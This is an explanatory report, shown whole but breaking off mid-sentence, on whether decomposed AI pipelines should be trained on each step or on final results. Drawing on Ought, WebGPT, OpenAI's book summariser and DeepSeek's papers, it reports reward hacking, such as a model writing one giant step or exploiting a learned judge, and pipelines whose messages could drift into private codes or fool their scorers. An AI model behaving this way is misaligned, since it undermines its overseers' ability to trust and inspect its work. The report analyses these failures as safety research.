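# Training decomposed AI reasoning systems on each step or on the final result

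## Decomposed reasoning systems and the two ways to train them

A decomposed reasoning system answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller tasks. Each task goes to a separate call to a language model, a program that reads text and writes text in reply. The output of one call becomes the input of another until the system produces a final answer, and the whole chain is called a pipeline. People can read what passes between the calls to check how the system reached its answer. Each call receives only the information the designer chooses to give it.

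Developers can train such a system by judging each step on its own merits, or by scoring the final answer and using that score to adjust every step. AI safety researchers disagree about whether training on the final answer leaves the steps readable, and about how much performance is lost by judging steps instead.

Ought, the research organisation that built the literature-review assistant Elicit, promoted the design under the name factored cognition. Ought's tutorial *Factored Cognition* describes it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". The independence matters most, because someone who sees only a single subtask's input and output should be able to tell whether the output is good.

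### A literature review as a pipeline

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay from 2022, gives the example of a person who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt them, and lists the steps that this person might follow. As a pipeline, the steps take in and pass on the following:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify | "Will iron supplements help me or hurt me?" | A sharper question: which iron, which supplement, which benefits, and what would settle the decision |
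| Search | The sharper question and related search terms | A list of candidate papers |
| Screen (once per study) | One study and the question | Answers on three points: relevance to the question and the person, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable |
| Discard | The screening answers for all studies | The studies that passed on every point |
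| Synthesise | The remaining studies | A summary answer that explains the evidence |
| Relax (if no study remains) | The question that found nothing | A looser question, which goes back to the search step |

If a search finds forty papers, the pipeline makes forty screening calls, each of which needs only one paper. The discarding step can be done with a line of ordinary code instead of a language model. Ought conceded that the process was far from great, but a reader who doubts the final summary can look up the screening answers for a trial and find out why the pipeline dropped it.

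Ought later built a working part of such a review. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that reads reports of medical trials and decides whether each trial used a placebo. Its worked example is a trial that gave communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo. One model call compared pairs of paragraphs to find those most relevant to identifying the trial's groups. The next call read the top paragraphs and returned "Azithromycin, Placebo". Further calls described each group, including that the placebo came in an identical bottle. Asked whether any group looked like a placebo group, the model returned "Yes". It also returned "Yes" when asked whether participants could tell which group they were in, which seems inconsistent with the identical bottles, and that branch of the pipeline ended in "Unclear".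 A separate branch asked the placebo question about each paragraph and got a "Yes", which determined the final answer.

The mistake was visible because the step had its own output. Reppert and colleagues read such traces and found that the branch about groups added almost nothing, and that the paragraph-by-paragraph branch accounted for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy, from 71% to 98% of 48 cases. The task was not demanding (a simple keyword search reached 94%), and the model dates from 2022. The example shows the kind of inspection that a decomposed system allows.

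### The two update rules

A pipeline has n steps. Step i receives an input, usually the question and some earlier messages, and produces a message mᵢ. In the iron review, m₁ is the sharper question and m₂ is the list of papers. The last message, mₙ, is the answer y.

Given an input, a language model's policy, πᵢ, assigns a probability to every possible message. The probability of the message that step i produced is πᵢ(mᵢ). The gradient of the logarithm of this probability, ∇ log πᵢ(mᵢ), is the direction in which to move the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, to make that message more likely. Both kinds of training move the weights along this direction, but they multiply it by different numbers.

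| | Outcome-based training | Process-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the weights of step i | R(y) × ∇ log πᵢ(mᵢ) | rᵢ(mᵢ) × ∇ log πᵢ(mᵢ) |
| What the multiplier measures | How good the final answer is | How well this message does its own task |
| What the trainer needs | A judge of final answers | A judge for each kind of step |

R(y) is one number for the final answer, for instance 1 if a reviewer accepts the summary on iron and 0 if not. The local score rᵢ(mᵢ) is a number for one message. Whoever sets it may look at the step's input and at the message, but not at R(y). A positive multiplier makes the message more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. (Trainers also multiply by a small constant that keeps each change modest.)

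The outcome-based rule follows from a short calculation. For a single step, the expected score is the sum over all possible messages of π(m)R(m). Its gradient is the sum of R(m)∇π(m). Because ∇π(m) equals π(m)∇ log π(m), the gradient is also the average of R(m)∇ log π(m) over messages the model itself produces. So the trainer can run the system, score the result, and get an estimate of the gradient that is right on average. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proves the general version for any network of random steps, in which each step's gradient of log-probability is multiplied by the sum of the costs downstream of it. In a pipeline of text messages with one score at the end, this reduces to the rule in the table. The trainer does not need to know how the parts in between work, so the method applies to a pipeline with a commercial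 search engine in the middle.

The theorem also distinguishes process-based training from a similar method, in which the trainer scores each step locally but credits step i with the sum of its own score and those of all later steps. Step i can then gain by producing whatever output raises the later scores. Under the process-based rule, step i receives only its own score, rᵢ.

Credit assignment means deciding how much each step contributed to a result, and therefore how strongly training should reinforce it. The plain outcome-based rule gives every step the same R(y). Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, points out that a model acting over dozens of turns may make one wrong tool call at turn 3, and the correct actions after it then receive the same penalty as the error. The survey collects 56 methods that try to divide a final reward more finely.

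*Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) applies the equal split to pipelines. It adapts Group Relative Policy Optimization, a popular training algorithm, to systems of several modules. The trainer runs the system several times on one input, subtracts the group's average score from each run's score, and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the multiplier for every module call in that run. Suppose four runs of the iron review end in summaries that score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the multipliers are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a screening call in one of the good runs wrongly rejected a sound trial, but the summary was still right because other trials supported the same conclusion, the wrong rejection gets +1, whereas a checker who compared it with the trial itself would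 have marked it down.

Much of this unfairness averages out over many runs. If wrong rejections occur with bad summaries more often than with good ones, training discourages those rejections on balance. But the average reflects a message's effect on R(y) by any route, and the outcome-based formula doesn't include the role the designer gave the step. The process-based formula omits the quality of the final answer, so steps that each score well may still add up to a poor answer. Process-based training also has no final score to divide among the steps, so the judges of the steps have to assign credit themselves, which requires knowing what a good search query or a fair screening verdict looks like.

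Both formulas simplify by treating each πᵢ as a separate model, but Ziems and colleagues had all trainable modules share one set of adjustable weights. A reward for writing better queries therefore also changes the model that writes the answers.

### The spectrum between process and outcome

Ought presented process and outcome as the ends of a spectrum and expected most real systems to fall between them. Its example is a system that answers questions by searching the web. At the outcome end, a developer trains one neural network to map questions to answers. At the process end, the developer trains separate networks to turn questions into search queries, search results into relevant extracts, and long answers into short ones. Each network learns from human demonstrations of its task or human feedback on it. In between, the developer keeps the separate tasks but lets the system learn whatever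 queries lead to highly rated final answers.

Whether a system's parts have names does not determine its place on this spectrum. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has one part for representing the board, one for predicting what happens next and one for choosing moves. Training adjusts all three together so that they win games and agree with one another. Ought argues that the predicting part therefore need not contain anything a person would recognise as a picture of the game.

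Ought's example of the mixed case is WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions by searching and quoting from the web. WebGPT fits the label, but its training began with imitation, whereas Ought says it learned its queries from final ratings instead of imitating human ones. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a text-only browser and trained the model to issue the same commands: search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage, and stop. This is the simplest form of process-based training, with a human's message in place of mᵢ and a multiplier of 1.

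After the imitation stage, labellers compared about 21,500 pairs of finished answers, including their references, and their choices were used to train a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings. In one version of WebGPT, outcome-based reinforcement learning then adjusted the browsing commands using the reward model's score at the end of each session, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained model. The best version skipped reinforcement learning. It produced 64 answers per question and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest, so the outcome score was used to select among finished runs without changing any weights. Labellers preferred this version to imitation alone 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the version with reinforcement learning.

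WebGPT is therefore a mixed system in two ways, only one of which trains the steps on results. Nakano and colleagues also noted that judging answers by their references gave the model an incentive to pick references that labellers would find convincing, even where these did not reflect a fair assessment of the evidence.

### Three practices with one name

Researchers use the term "process supervision" for at least three practices. Ought uses it to mean training each subtask separately, against its own standard, as in the iron review. Ought hopes this will make systems safe because each part is small and has a role people understand.

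In work on mathematics, "process supervision" usually refers to supervising a single model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* defines it as feedback on each individual step of that reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a model's solution, and used the marks to train a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. In this setting one model writes all the steps with access to everything it wrote earlier, and nothing guarantees that the answer depends on the written steps. Reppert and colleagues contrast this with a pipeline in which a second call receives only the first call's output, and no other information from which it could solve the task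 directly, so that output must have contributed to the answer.

The remaining practice, foresight approval, concerns agents, which are models that take actions such as running code or sending messages. An overseer rewards each action for how useful it looks before anyone knows its consequences. Ought's essay gives the example of a business adviser that learns from decisions a supervisor endorses in advance instead of from later profits. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a training method that passes no later reward back to an earlier action. The method does not require small subtasks, since a step can be as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately.

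Holden Karnofsky used the phrase "process-based supervision" for a version of this idea and cited Ought for it, which helped to blur the distinction between his proposal and Ought's. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* argues that the two rely on different ingredients. This difference affects which evidence applies to each. An experiment on labelled steps in maths solutions provides little evidence about whether a pipeline's search queries keep to their stated role, because those solutions have no separate modules.

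### Step scores computed from final results

Scores for individual steps can be derived from the final result. Uesato and colleagues trained a second reward model alongside the one that learned from annotators. It also scored every step, but the training label for each step was whether that solution had ended in the right answer. Other methods estimate a step's advantage, which is the expected final score after the step minus the expected final score before it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that a system trained to earn the highest total of these advantages also earns the highest expected final score, whichever policy the advantages were measured on. The trainer needs a way to check answers or to run the system onward from a given step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training a model to judge whole solutions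 can also make it better at judging single steps.

This report counts training on any such scores as outcome-based, whatever their inventors call them. Replacing R(y) with the advantage, computed for the current pipeline, leaves the average update exactly the same and changes only the noise, so the step still moves toward whatever raises the final score. Farquhar and colleagues make the same distinction by requiring that foresight approval not depend on observing what the action led to. They note that this excludes several automatic ways of producing step-level feedback.

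Step-based and result-based training are harder to separate when humans do the judging. Uesato and colleagues observe that a person evaluating an intermediate step may be judging the step itself or deferring to the outcome. Their annotators could see the model's complete solution and a reference solution. The same difficulty arises in the design of Ought's placebo pipeline. Its developers corrected individual steps by hand, but they chose which steps to correct by comparing final answers with known correct ones.

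## The case for training each subtask on its own merits

In Ought's essay, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun give two reasons to judge each step separately. The first is that no part of the system then gains by gaming the score for final results. The second is that many important tasks have no usable final score.

### No reward for gaming the final score

The argument about gaming has five steps:

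1. Any score for final results is a stand-in for what people want. It cannot fully separate results that are good from results that look good.
2. Outcome-based training reinforces whatever raises the score. Once a system is capable enough, the easiest way to raise it may be to deceive the people who do the scoring or tamper with their instruments.
3. People can instead build a system from components whose roles they understand.
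4. They can build each component on the strength of an argument that it will fill its role well, without consulting the final score.
5. No component then gains anything by gaming the final score.

Ought drew the conclusion cautiously, writing that under these conditions "we may be able to avoid this failure mode".

Suppose the people who score final summaries in the iron review prefer confident ones. A screening call that drops trials with awkward results will tend to earn higher scores, because the summary then needs fewer caveats, and outcome-based training will reinforce the habit. A checker who looked only at the trial would give such a rejection a lower score.

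Ought points to other fields where people trust a result because they understand how it came about. Engineers had confidence in the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists have no record of when the first stone tools were made, so they date the tools by the sediment around them, and the sediment by minerals that preserve the earth's past magnetic polarity.

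These comparisons make local scoring look somewhat easier for a pipeline of language models than it is. An engineer can specify what a telescope's hinge must do and then test the hinge. There is no such specification for whether a trial's risk of bias is acceptable, so the score for that step is the opinion of another person or model, and a model can learn to exploit that too. Local scoring replaces the incentive to game the final measure with an incentive to please a local judge, which is an improvement because the local judge has a smaller piece of work to examine.

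### Tasks with no outcome to train on

If a model forecasts a vaccine's effects over thirty years, a trainer can't calculate R(y), the reward for the final result, until those years have passed. The trainer can still score the steps today by checking whether the search found the relevant trials, whether an extract reports a trial correctly, and whether an estimate follows from the figures it uses. Ought lists government policy, institutional planning and AI alignment research as similar tasks.

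Outcome data is plentiful and easy to collect for some tasks, such as keeping people engaged with videos, persuading them in short conversations and developing new toxic molecules. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will improve fastest at these tasks. Ought wanted step-level training to shift progress toward careful long-range reasoning.

Reppert and colleagues warn against training on readers' ratings of the forecast instead. Where quality depends on assumptions and evidence, feedback on the output alone may produce work that looks good, and even systematic, but is worse in the ways that are hard to measure.

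The argument depends on reliably breaking the long task into short ones, which Ought calls the fundamental problem for process-based systems. Step-level scores make training possible when outcomes are missing, but in those cases nobody can check whether steps that each score well produce an accurate forecast.

### Inspectable and bounded

Ought calls supervision of process "safety by construction". The phrase combines two claims that need different things to be true.

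The system is inspectable if a person can learn how it reached its answer by reading the messages between its steps. This requires that each step use the messages it receives in the sense a human reader would give them, and that the messages contain everything later steps use. Suppose outcome-based training has turned the screening answer "high risk of bias" into a signal that a trial contradicts the others. The record will then mislead readers about why the trial was dropped. If the call that writes the summary relies on information about a famous trial from the model's original training, the record will be incomplete even though every message in it is accurate.

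Isolating the steps helps only partly. As Reppert and colleagues argue, it can ensure that a message contributed to the result, but it cannot ensure that the model and the reader interpret the message the same way. Even ensuring that the message contributed depends on the assumption that the later call could not have solved the task without it, and a language model already has a great deal of knowledge.

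The system is bounded if each step does its own task and none works toward a goal that spans the pipeline, so every step must be indifferent to what happens after it. Under process-based training, the score rᵢ(mᵢ) depends only on the step's input and its message, so for any given input, replacing every later step would not change the training signal for step i. Under outcome-based training, the signal depends on the expected value of R(y) after message mᵢ, which changes whenever a later step changes, so step i learns to produce whatever works on the steps that follow it.

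A bounded system needs an indifferent training signal, but that may not be enough, since a model could acquire aims of its own elsewhere. Ought proposed keeping the steps small, because a component with little computing power and little unreadable memory has less room to hide extensive knowledge from its overseers. Ought claimed only that this helps somewhat.

A system can score each step separately without making the steps' outputs readable, and it can have readable outputs without scoring steps separately. For example, a step that turns documents into lists of numbers can be trained only to let a fixed decoder recover the text. Its score is local, but people can't read its output. People could read the search commands of the WebGPT version trained on ratings of its final answers, but training had adjusted those commands for their effect on the answer.

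### Why named parts can lose their meaning

MuZero is a game-playing program whose three parts learn together to win, and the final score doesn't determine what each part means. Ought describes the parts as just a few functions that are useful when chained together. The function h turns the board into an internal state, g takes a state and a move and returns the next state, and f takes a state and returns an estimate of who will win and a probability for each move.

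A score based on winning does not determine what the program's internal states mean. Suppose a new version of h computes h and then scrambles the result with any reversible function. If a new g unscrambles its input, applies g and scrambles the result again, and a new f unscrambles its input and then applies f, the scrambling cancels out. The new program makes the same moves and wins the same games, so the score cannot favour the version whose states resemble a board.

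The same reasoning applies to a text pipeline. If one call wrote its extracts in a private code and the next call decoded them, the summary and its score would be unchanged. A private code would not work everywhere in a pipeline, since a commercial search engine returns nothing useful for a query written in one. Language models also start out writing ordinary language, whereas MuZero's networks start with no meaning at all. The final score therefore does not require messages to keep their plain meaning, but experiments are needed to find out how far training moves them away from it. A local judge does keep messages to their plain meaning, because it has to read a message to score it.

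### Two attractors

Ought also tried to predict which kind of system would prevail. It described both kinds of training as attractors, meaning states that are hard to leave once a design is entrenched.

Developers are drawn to optimizing for outcomes because it almost always improves the one overall measure they track. They start with a meaningful set of subtasks and adjust the components to raise that measure. The adjustments also change what the components do, and before long nobody can interpret them separately. Ought expected that developers would eventually face strong pressure to optimize most digital systems this way.

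The mechanism that pulls a system toward process-based training is more complicated, and it assumes an advanced system that helps govern its own development. One component proposes changes and gives reasons for them, and another weighs the pros and cons of each proposal before it takes effect. If the first component proposes new weights for a search step simply because they raise the overall score, the second rejects the proposal because the search step would no longer have a role that makes sense apart from the overall goal. This keeps the system process-based.

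Ought conceded that this makes the basin around process-based systems look "a lot more narrow" than the basin around outcome-based ones. The mechanism protects only individual systems and doesn't stop a competitor from building an outcome-based one. It also needs a fairly sharp distinction between components with a clear role and those without one. A commenter on Ought's essay asked why anyone maintaining such a system would install the rule, given the pressure to optimise for results. The commenter thought lower cost was a better reason to hope for modular systems, because a developer can train a general vision network once and reuse it in many robots.

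In 2022 Ought thought process-based systems were ahead, since most software used little machine learning and used it for small, separate jobs. But it acknowledged the opposite trend within machine learning, where researchers in computer vision and language processing had replaced their early structured systems with networks trained end to end, which performed much better. A year later, Reppert and colleagues expected that, without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

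The prediction matters for policy because Ought did not think every system had to be purely process-based. It thought that people would "likely" be in good shape if, when AI becomes able to transform society, most systems are largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based optimisation. If early advanced systems cause trouble, developers would probably switch to process-based systems for the highest-stakes uses, provided that someone had already worked out how to build them.

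### Anthropic's endorsement in 2023

The idea soon had support from Anthropic, the major AI developer behind the Claude models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) has a section on learning processes instead of achieving outcomes. The section compares outcome-oriented learning to trial and error, and process-oriented learning to practising with a coach who cares more about the pupil's methods than about success in the practice rounds.

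Anthropic listed three benefits of process-oriented learning. Human experts would continue to understand the individual steps, because people would encourage a step only if it had been justified to them. Systems would not be rewarded for succeeding in inscrutable or harmful ways. They would also not be rewarded for deception or for acquiring resources as a means to an end, since humans or their proxies would penalize such steps. The company concluded that this approach "may be the most promising path" to safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities. It also wanted to study the method's limits and what goes wrong when developers combine it with training on final results.

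Anthropic's statement endorses the principle but does not mention pipelines of separate calls. Its plan to reward processes for their "efficacy and comprehensibility" is also loosely worded, because a trainer who measures efficacy by results is training on outcomes again.

The passage remained on Anthropic's website in 2026 with no note of revision, but the company has given the idea less prominence elsewhere. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from 2025, has headings for scalable oversight (supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors) and for whether a chain of thought is faithful, but none for process-oriented learning. It discusses the same danger, a model that learns to exploit its overseers' errors, and proposes remedies such as giving the overseers AI assistance. Anthropic does not claim that the list is complete, and it said in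 the 2023 statement that it expected its approach to change quickly. Neither document retracts the endorsement, which is best read as Anthropic's view in March 2023.

### Finding and repairing faulty steps

The placebo pipeline came from a wider test of whether developers can use readable steps to improve a system. Reppert and colleagues started with a simple pipeline, ran it on papers for which they had correct answers, and searched the record of each failed run for the step that went wrong. They fixed that step and repeated the cycle. To help find these steps, they built a viewer that shows the input, output and source code of every call.

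The initial pipeline first selected the paragraph most relevant to a question, then answered from that paragraph. It misclassified 14 trials as having no placebo, and in all 14 the selection step had missed the clearest evidence. For a trial of vitamin C in patients with sepsis, the selected paragraph mentioned a "placebo group" only while reporting results. Another part of the paper explained that this group received dextrose in water.

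A harder question was how well participants had kept to their treatment. The starting pipeline made 64 errors on 135 groups of participants. In 51 of them, it wrongly replied that the paper did not mention the matter, because the selection step had passed on text that lacked the information. The answering call had read that text correctly. A local judge would therefore have approved all 51 replies, while a score for the final answer would have penalised the answering call along with the selection step.

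The developers used the diagnosis to decide which steps to repair. For each paragraph, they measured the probability that the model would reply that the excerpt did not mention the answer, and they kept the paragraphs for which this probability was low. The selection step then found 76% of the relevant paragraphs, up from 9%. They also gave the answering step examples of good answers written by experts. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers on held-out test sets before and after these repairs.

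| Task | Test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups in each experiment | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Report how well participants kept to treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The last row shows how the design, which the developers had worked out on medical trials, performed on papers in another field. The repairs had side effects, though. On the treatment question, they cut wrong replies of "not mentioned" from 51 to 18 but doubled the cases in which the pipeline reported something the paper did not mention, from 6 to 12.

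These results are good evidence that people who have the correct answers can find a fault by reading the steps, at least with 2022 models, but they are weak evidence about training. Reppert and colleagues never adjusted a model's weights to raise the final score, so no step was under the pressure that is supposed to make messages drift. They did train some classifiers for the selection step on paragraphs that experts had checked, which is process-based training in the strict sense, and selection accuracy rose from 72% to 94%. But the design with the best final answers used a general model without this extra training.

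### Summarising books from the bottom up

OpenAI had already trained a whole decomposed system on local judgements. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels of more than 100,000 words, although the model could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time. An ordinary program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, the program joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. Three rounds of combining usually produced a single summary of the book.

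Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, a reward model was trained to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the summarising model to score well on the reward model. The labellers judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree, so when they compared two summaries of a chapter, they read the summaries of its passages but not the chapter itself. Wu and colleagues treated each summary as a separate training episode, and "no rewards propagate to other nodes of the tree". They therefore applied the process-based update rule to a system of several hundred steps.

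Wu and colleagues accounted for later steps in their instructions, which asked for summaries that followed smoothly from the preceding ones because the program would join them together. The model was rewarded for this smoothness as judged by a labeller, but not for its effect on higher-level summaries. Even so, the researchers generally found that more training on passages led to better-rated summaries at the next level.

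They tested the system on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had never seen, with two labellers reading each book. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than human-written ones. The model scored lower on whole books than on any individual task, because errors from each level accumulated. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The model summarized this as a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. A labeller who saw only the passage could easily have accepted the mistake.

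Wu and colleagues discuss a remedy that would keep rewards local. Labellers could check each summary against the part of the book it covers, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid. They found this appealing but put it off, partly because the model could not process enough text.

Much as Ought would hope, a reader who doubts an isolated fact in the final summary can trace it down through the tree of summaries to the original passage. But some facts came from the model's earlier training instead of the book. When the researchers renamed the characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, a name that the altered text no longer used for him. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy. So the messages between steps did not carry everything that the steps used, even though no reward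 had passed between the steps.

Local training may not fully keep each step to its role. At one point, reinforcement learning with purely local rewards left the model with a strong preference for summaries that began by saying that some character "reflects". Training on one step can also change the output of another without any reward flowing back, because the same model wrote the summaries at every level and its weights were shared. The best model trained on the whole tree did better on higher-level summaries than the best model trained on only the first part of it, but worse on lower-level ones.

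The experiment did not include a version that rewarded passage summaries for the quality of the book summary, so it cannot show whether that reward would have made them drift. Wu and colleagues thought that training a model directly on whole books was probably infeasible with simple methods. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a single local task took. In the time needed for 100,000 local judgements, labellers could have covered at most 2,000 books. GPT-3 also could not process a whole book at once, though later models with much longer inputs can.

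## The case for training the whole system on its results

Errors accumulated in the book summariser, and its training could not correct them because no labeller scored a passage summary by its effect on the final summary. Outcome-based training adjusts each step according to the final result, which its supporters expect to improve performance. They also argue that, for many tasks, checking one answer takes less work than checking every step and leaves less room for gaming.

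### What local training leaves out

Local training adjusts each step until that step's own score stops rising. At that point, some small change to the weights will usually still raise the pipeline's average final score, because the local scores and the final score rarely peak at the same weights. This is why Ought conceded that end-to-end training almost always improves any single overall measure. The argument applies only to the measured score, which may rise while the answers get worse if the people rating them are easy to fool.

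Joint training could also let steps compensate for one another. In Ought's pipeline for reading medical trials, the selection call often passed on text that lacked the answer, and a judge scoring only that step would have needed to read the whole paper to notice. Penalizing wrong final answers doesn't require such a judge, and it could teach the selection call to pass on more text and the answering call to recognize which excerpts tend to be incomplete.

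The decomposition itself may also limit the system. Process-based training improves the steps a designer chose, but it cannot reveal that other steps would work better. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek made a similar argument in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model R1. It argued that a model trained to copy human reasoning can do no better than its examples and never explores better methods that people would not use.

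DeepSeek tested this by training a model called R1-Zero without any examples of reasoning. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had not rewarded either behavior.

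R1-Zero is a single model writing one chain of thought, so the result doesn't show that a hand-made pipeline would have done worse. The method also needed a strong starting model. DeepSeek got no meaningful improvement with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. Ought's partial answer to the worry about fixed plans was to treat decomposition as another subtask and let the system divide each question as it goes, but someone must then judge whether a division is good without seeing the answer it leads to.

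### When good steps do not add up

Local scores can lead training away from good answers even if they are right about every step. In *CAPO*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose language model to find the faulty steps in mathematics solutions, and reduced the reward for the tokens in those steps. When the penalty was too large, responses grew longer and the reward per token rose, but fewer final answers were correct. The model had learned to write long, simple steps that were correct but did little to solve the problem.

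To fix this, they gave the final answer more weight than the steps. They also found that step scores are more useful later in training. Early on, rewarding correct steps may slow progress, because a model can earn rewards for correct steps without reaching a solution. Later, when many responses reach the same answer, step scores help separate sound solutions from lucky ones.

### The precedent from vision and language

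Supporters of end-to-end training can point to the history of machine learning. Early image-recognition systems typically used hand-designed detectors for edges and textures, then passed the results to a separate classifier. Translation systems had separate components for matching words, translating phrases and ordering them. Researchers replaced both designs with neural networks whose parts all learn from the final label or translation. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) calls this "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning" and admits that Ought did not know how to make structured systems competitive on standard benchmarks.

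The precedent is strongest for tasks that resemble image classification and translation. Researchers had large collections of labelled images and translated sentences, so they could score final results easily. Nobody has a comparable collection of correct thirty-year forecasts. Ought also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI leaned towards outcome-based methods out of habit, even where those methods worked worse. In its view, both had better tools for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process.

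### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 but decided not to use them in training. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons, some of which apply to pipelines more than others.

One argument for training on results is that general reasoning has no clear unit that counts as a step. A model that writes its own steps can exploit this. *Logs of PURE*, the training records of a method that rewards individual steps, describes a version whose scoring favoured answers with fewer steps. The model learned to write each answer as one very long step. A pipeline is less vulnerable because its designer decides where each call begins and ends.

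DeepSeek also found it hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling does not scale. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million responses, in 10,400 rounds of 512. A simple program could grade the final answers by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against test cases. If each response had twenty steps, a step-level judge would have had to make more than 100 million judgements. Narrow subtasks may be easier to judge than passages from a long chain of thought, but training a pipeline on each step still requires a judgement for every call.

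The remaining reason is that a model can learn to exploit a learned judge. DeepSeek wrote that a process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes computing power and complicates the procedure. *Stop Summation* (2025), in which Cheng, Li and colleagues introduced PURE, reports that process reward models have rarely been used successfully in reinforcement learning and identifies reward hacking as a key challenge. The researchers largely prevented the hacking by adding a reward for correct final answers on about a tenth of the training problems.

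This last objection applies fully to pipelines, but it also applies to learned judges in general, whether they score steps or final answers. DeepSeek avoided both kinds for reasoning tasks. For general questions, where no rule could check the answer, it trained R1 on a learned model of human preferences. It used that model only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 rounds, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The claim that final answers are harder to game therefore holds where a rule can check them. The summary in the iron review would need a human or learned judge, and so would the steps leading to it.

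DeepSeek found process reward models good at ranking finished responses and useful for guiding a search, but thought they helped too little in large-scale training to justify the extra computation. It added that its failed attempts did not prove the approach unworkable, and it gave no figures from them.

DeepSeek also rewarded one feature of R1's reasoning, the proportion written in the intended language, because R1-Zero's chain of thought was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. This reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

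### Did proof checking change DeepSeek's view?

Ten months later, DeepSeek researchers described the limits of rewarding correct answers in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that a correct final answer is an unreliable guide to the quality of the reasoning, because a model can reach it through flawed logic or lucky errors. A proof often has no final number to check. Models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted bad proofs as valid.

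Shao and colleagues therefore trained a language model to grade proofs. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The grader earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But it could still earn reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it listed, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the grader's analyses, as rated by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

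The researchers then used the grader to train a model that writes proofs. As the proofs improved and their errors became harder to find, they ran the grader many times on each proof and retrained the grader on the faults confirmed by checking. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

DeepSeek had thus reversed part of its January position by using a learned judge for reasoning, even though the judge had to be retrained. But it had not returned to scoring steps. The judge checks the argument line by line and then gives the entire proof one score, so training rewards the whole proof as the result. Proofs are a special case because the reasoning is itself the product, whereas in most pipelines the steps are only a means of reaching the answer people want.

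DeepSeek's next major model followed the same pattern. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases to score work that is easy to check. For work that is harder to check, the model in training judges its own complete attempts against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains it to judge as well as to answer. The description of these rewards includes no separate score for each step.

### The problem with a shared reward

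Outcome-based training also has a technical difficulty. As the wrong rejection in the iron review illustrated, a shared reward reinforces useless and harmful steps whenever the answer is right. Suppose a pipeline answers correctly 80% of the time without a certain message and 60% of the time with it. The message is harmful, but training still rewards it in 60% of the runs that include it.

Most of this averages out over many runs, but it makes learning slower and noisier. If a step's messages never affect the answer, its updates average to zero over many runs, but each one can still change the messages. The messages can then drift at random, and nothing in the reward brings them back to the step's stated role.

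The problem grows with the length of the run. Zhang cites software-engineering agents that averaged about 64 turns per task, all of which would share one reward. The survey also describes an "echo trap", in which agents trained this way end up repeating the same tool call with the same inputs.

### Counterfactual credit

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, propose to reward an agent for the difference it makes. Their method, CCPO, compares the result of the whole system with the result when one agent is missing. They tested it on a pair of language models solving mathematics problems. The Thinker writes some reasoning, and the Solver reads the question and that reasoning and gives the answer. Training proceeds as follows:

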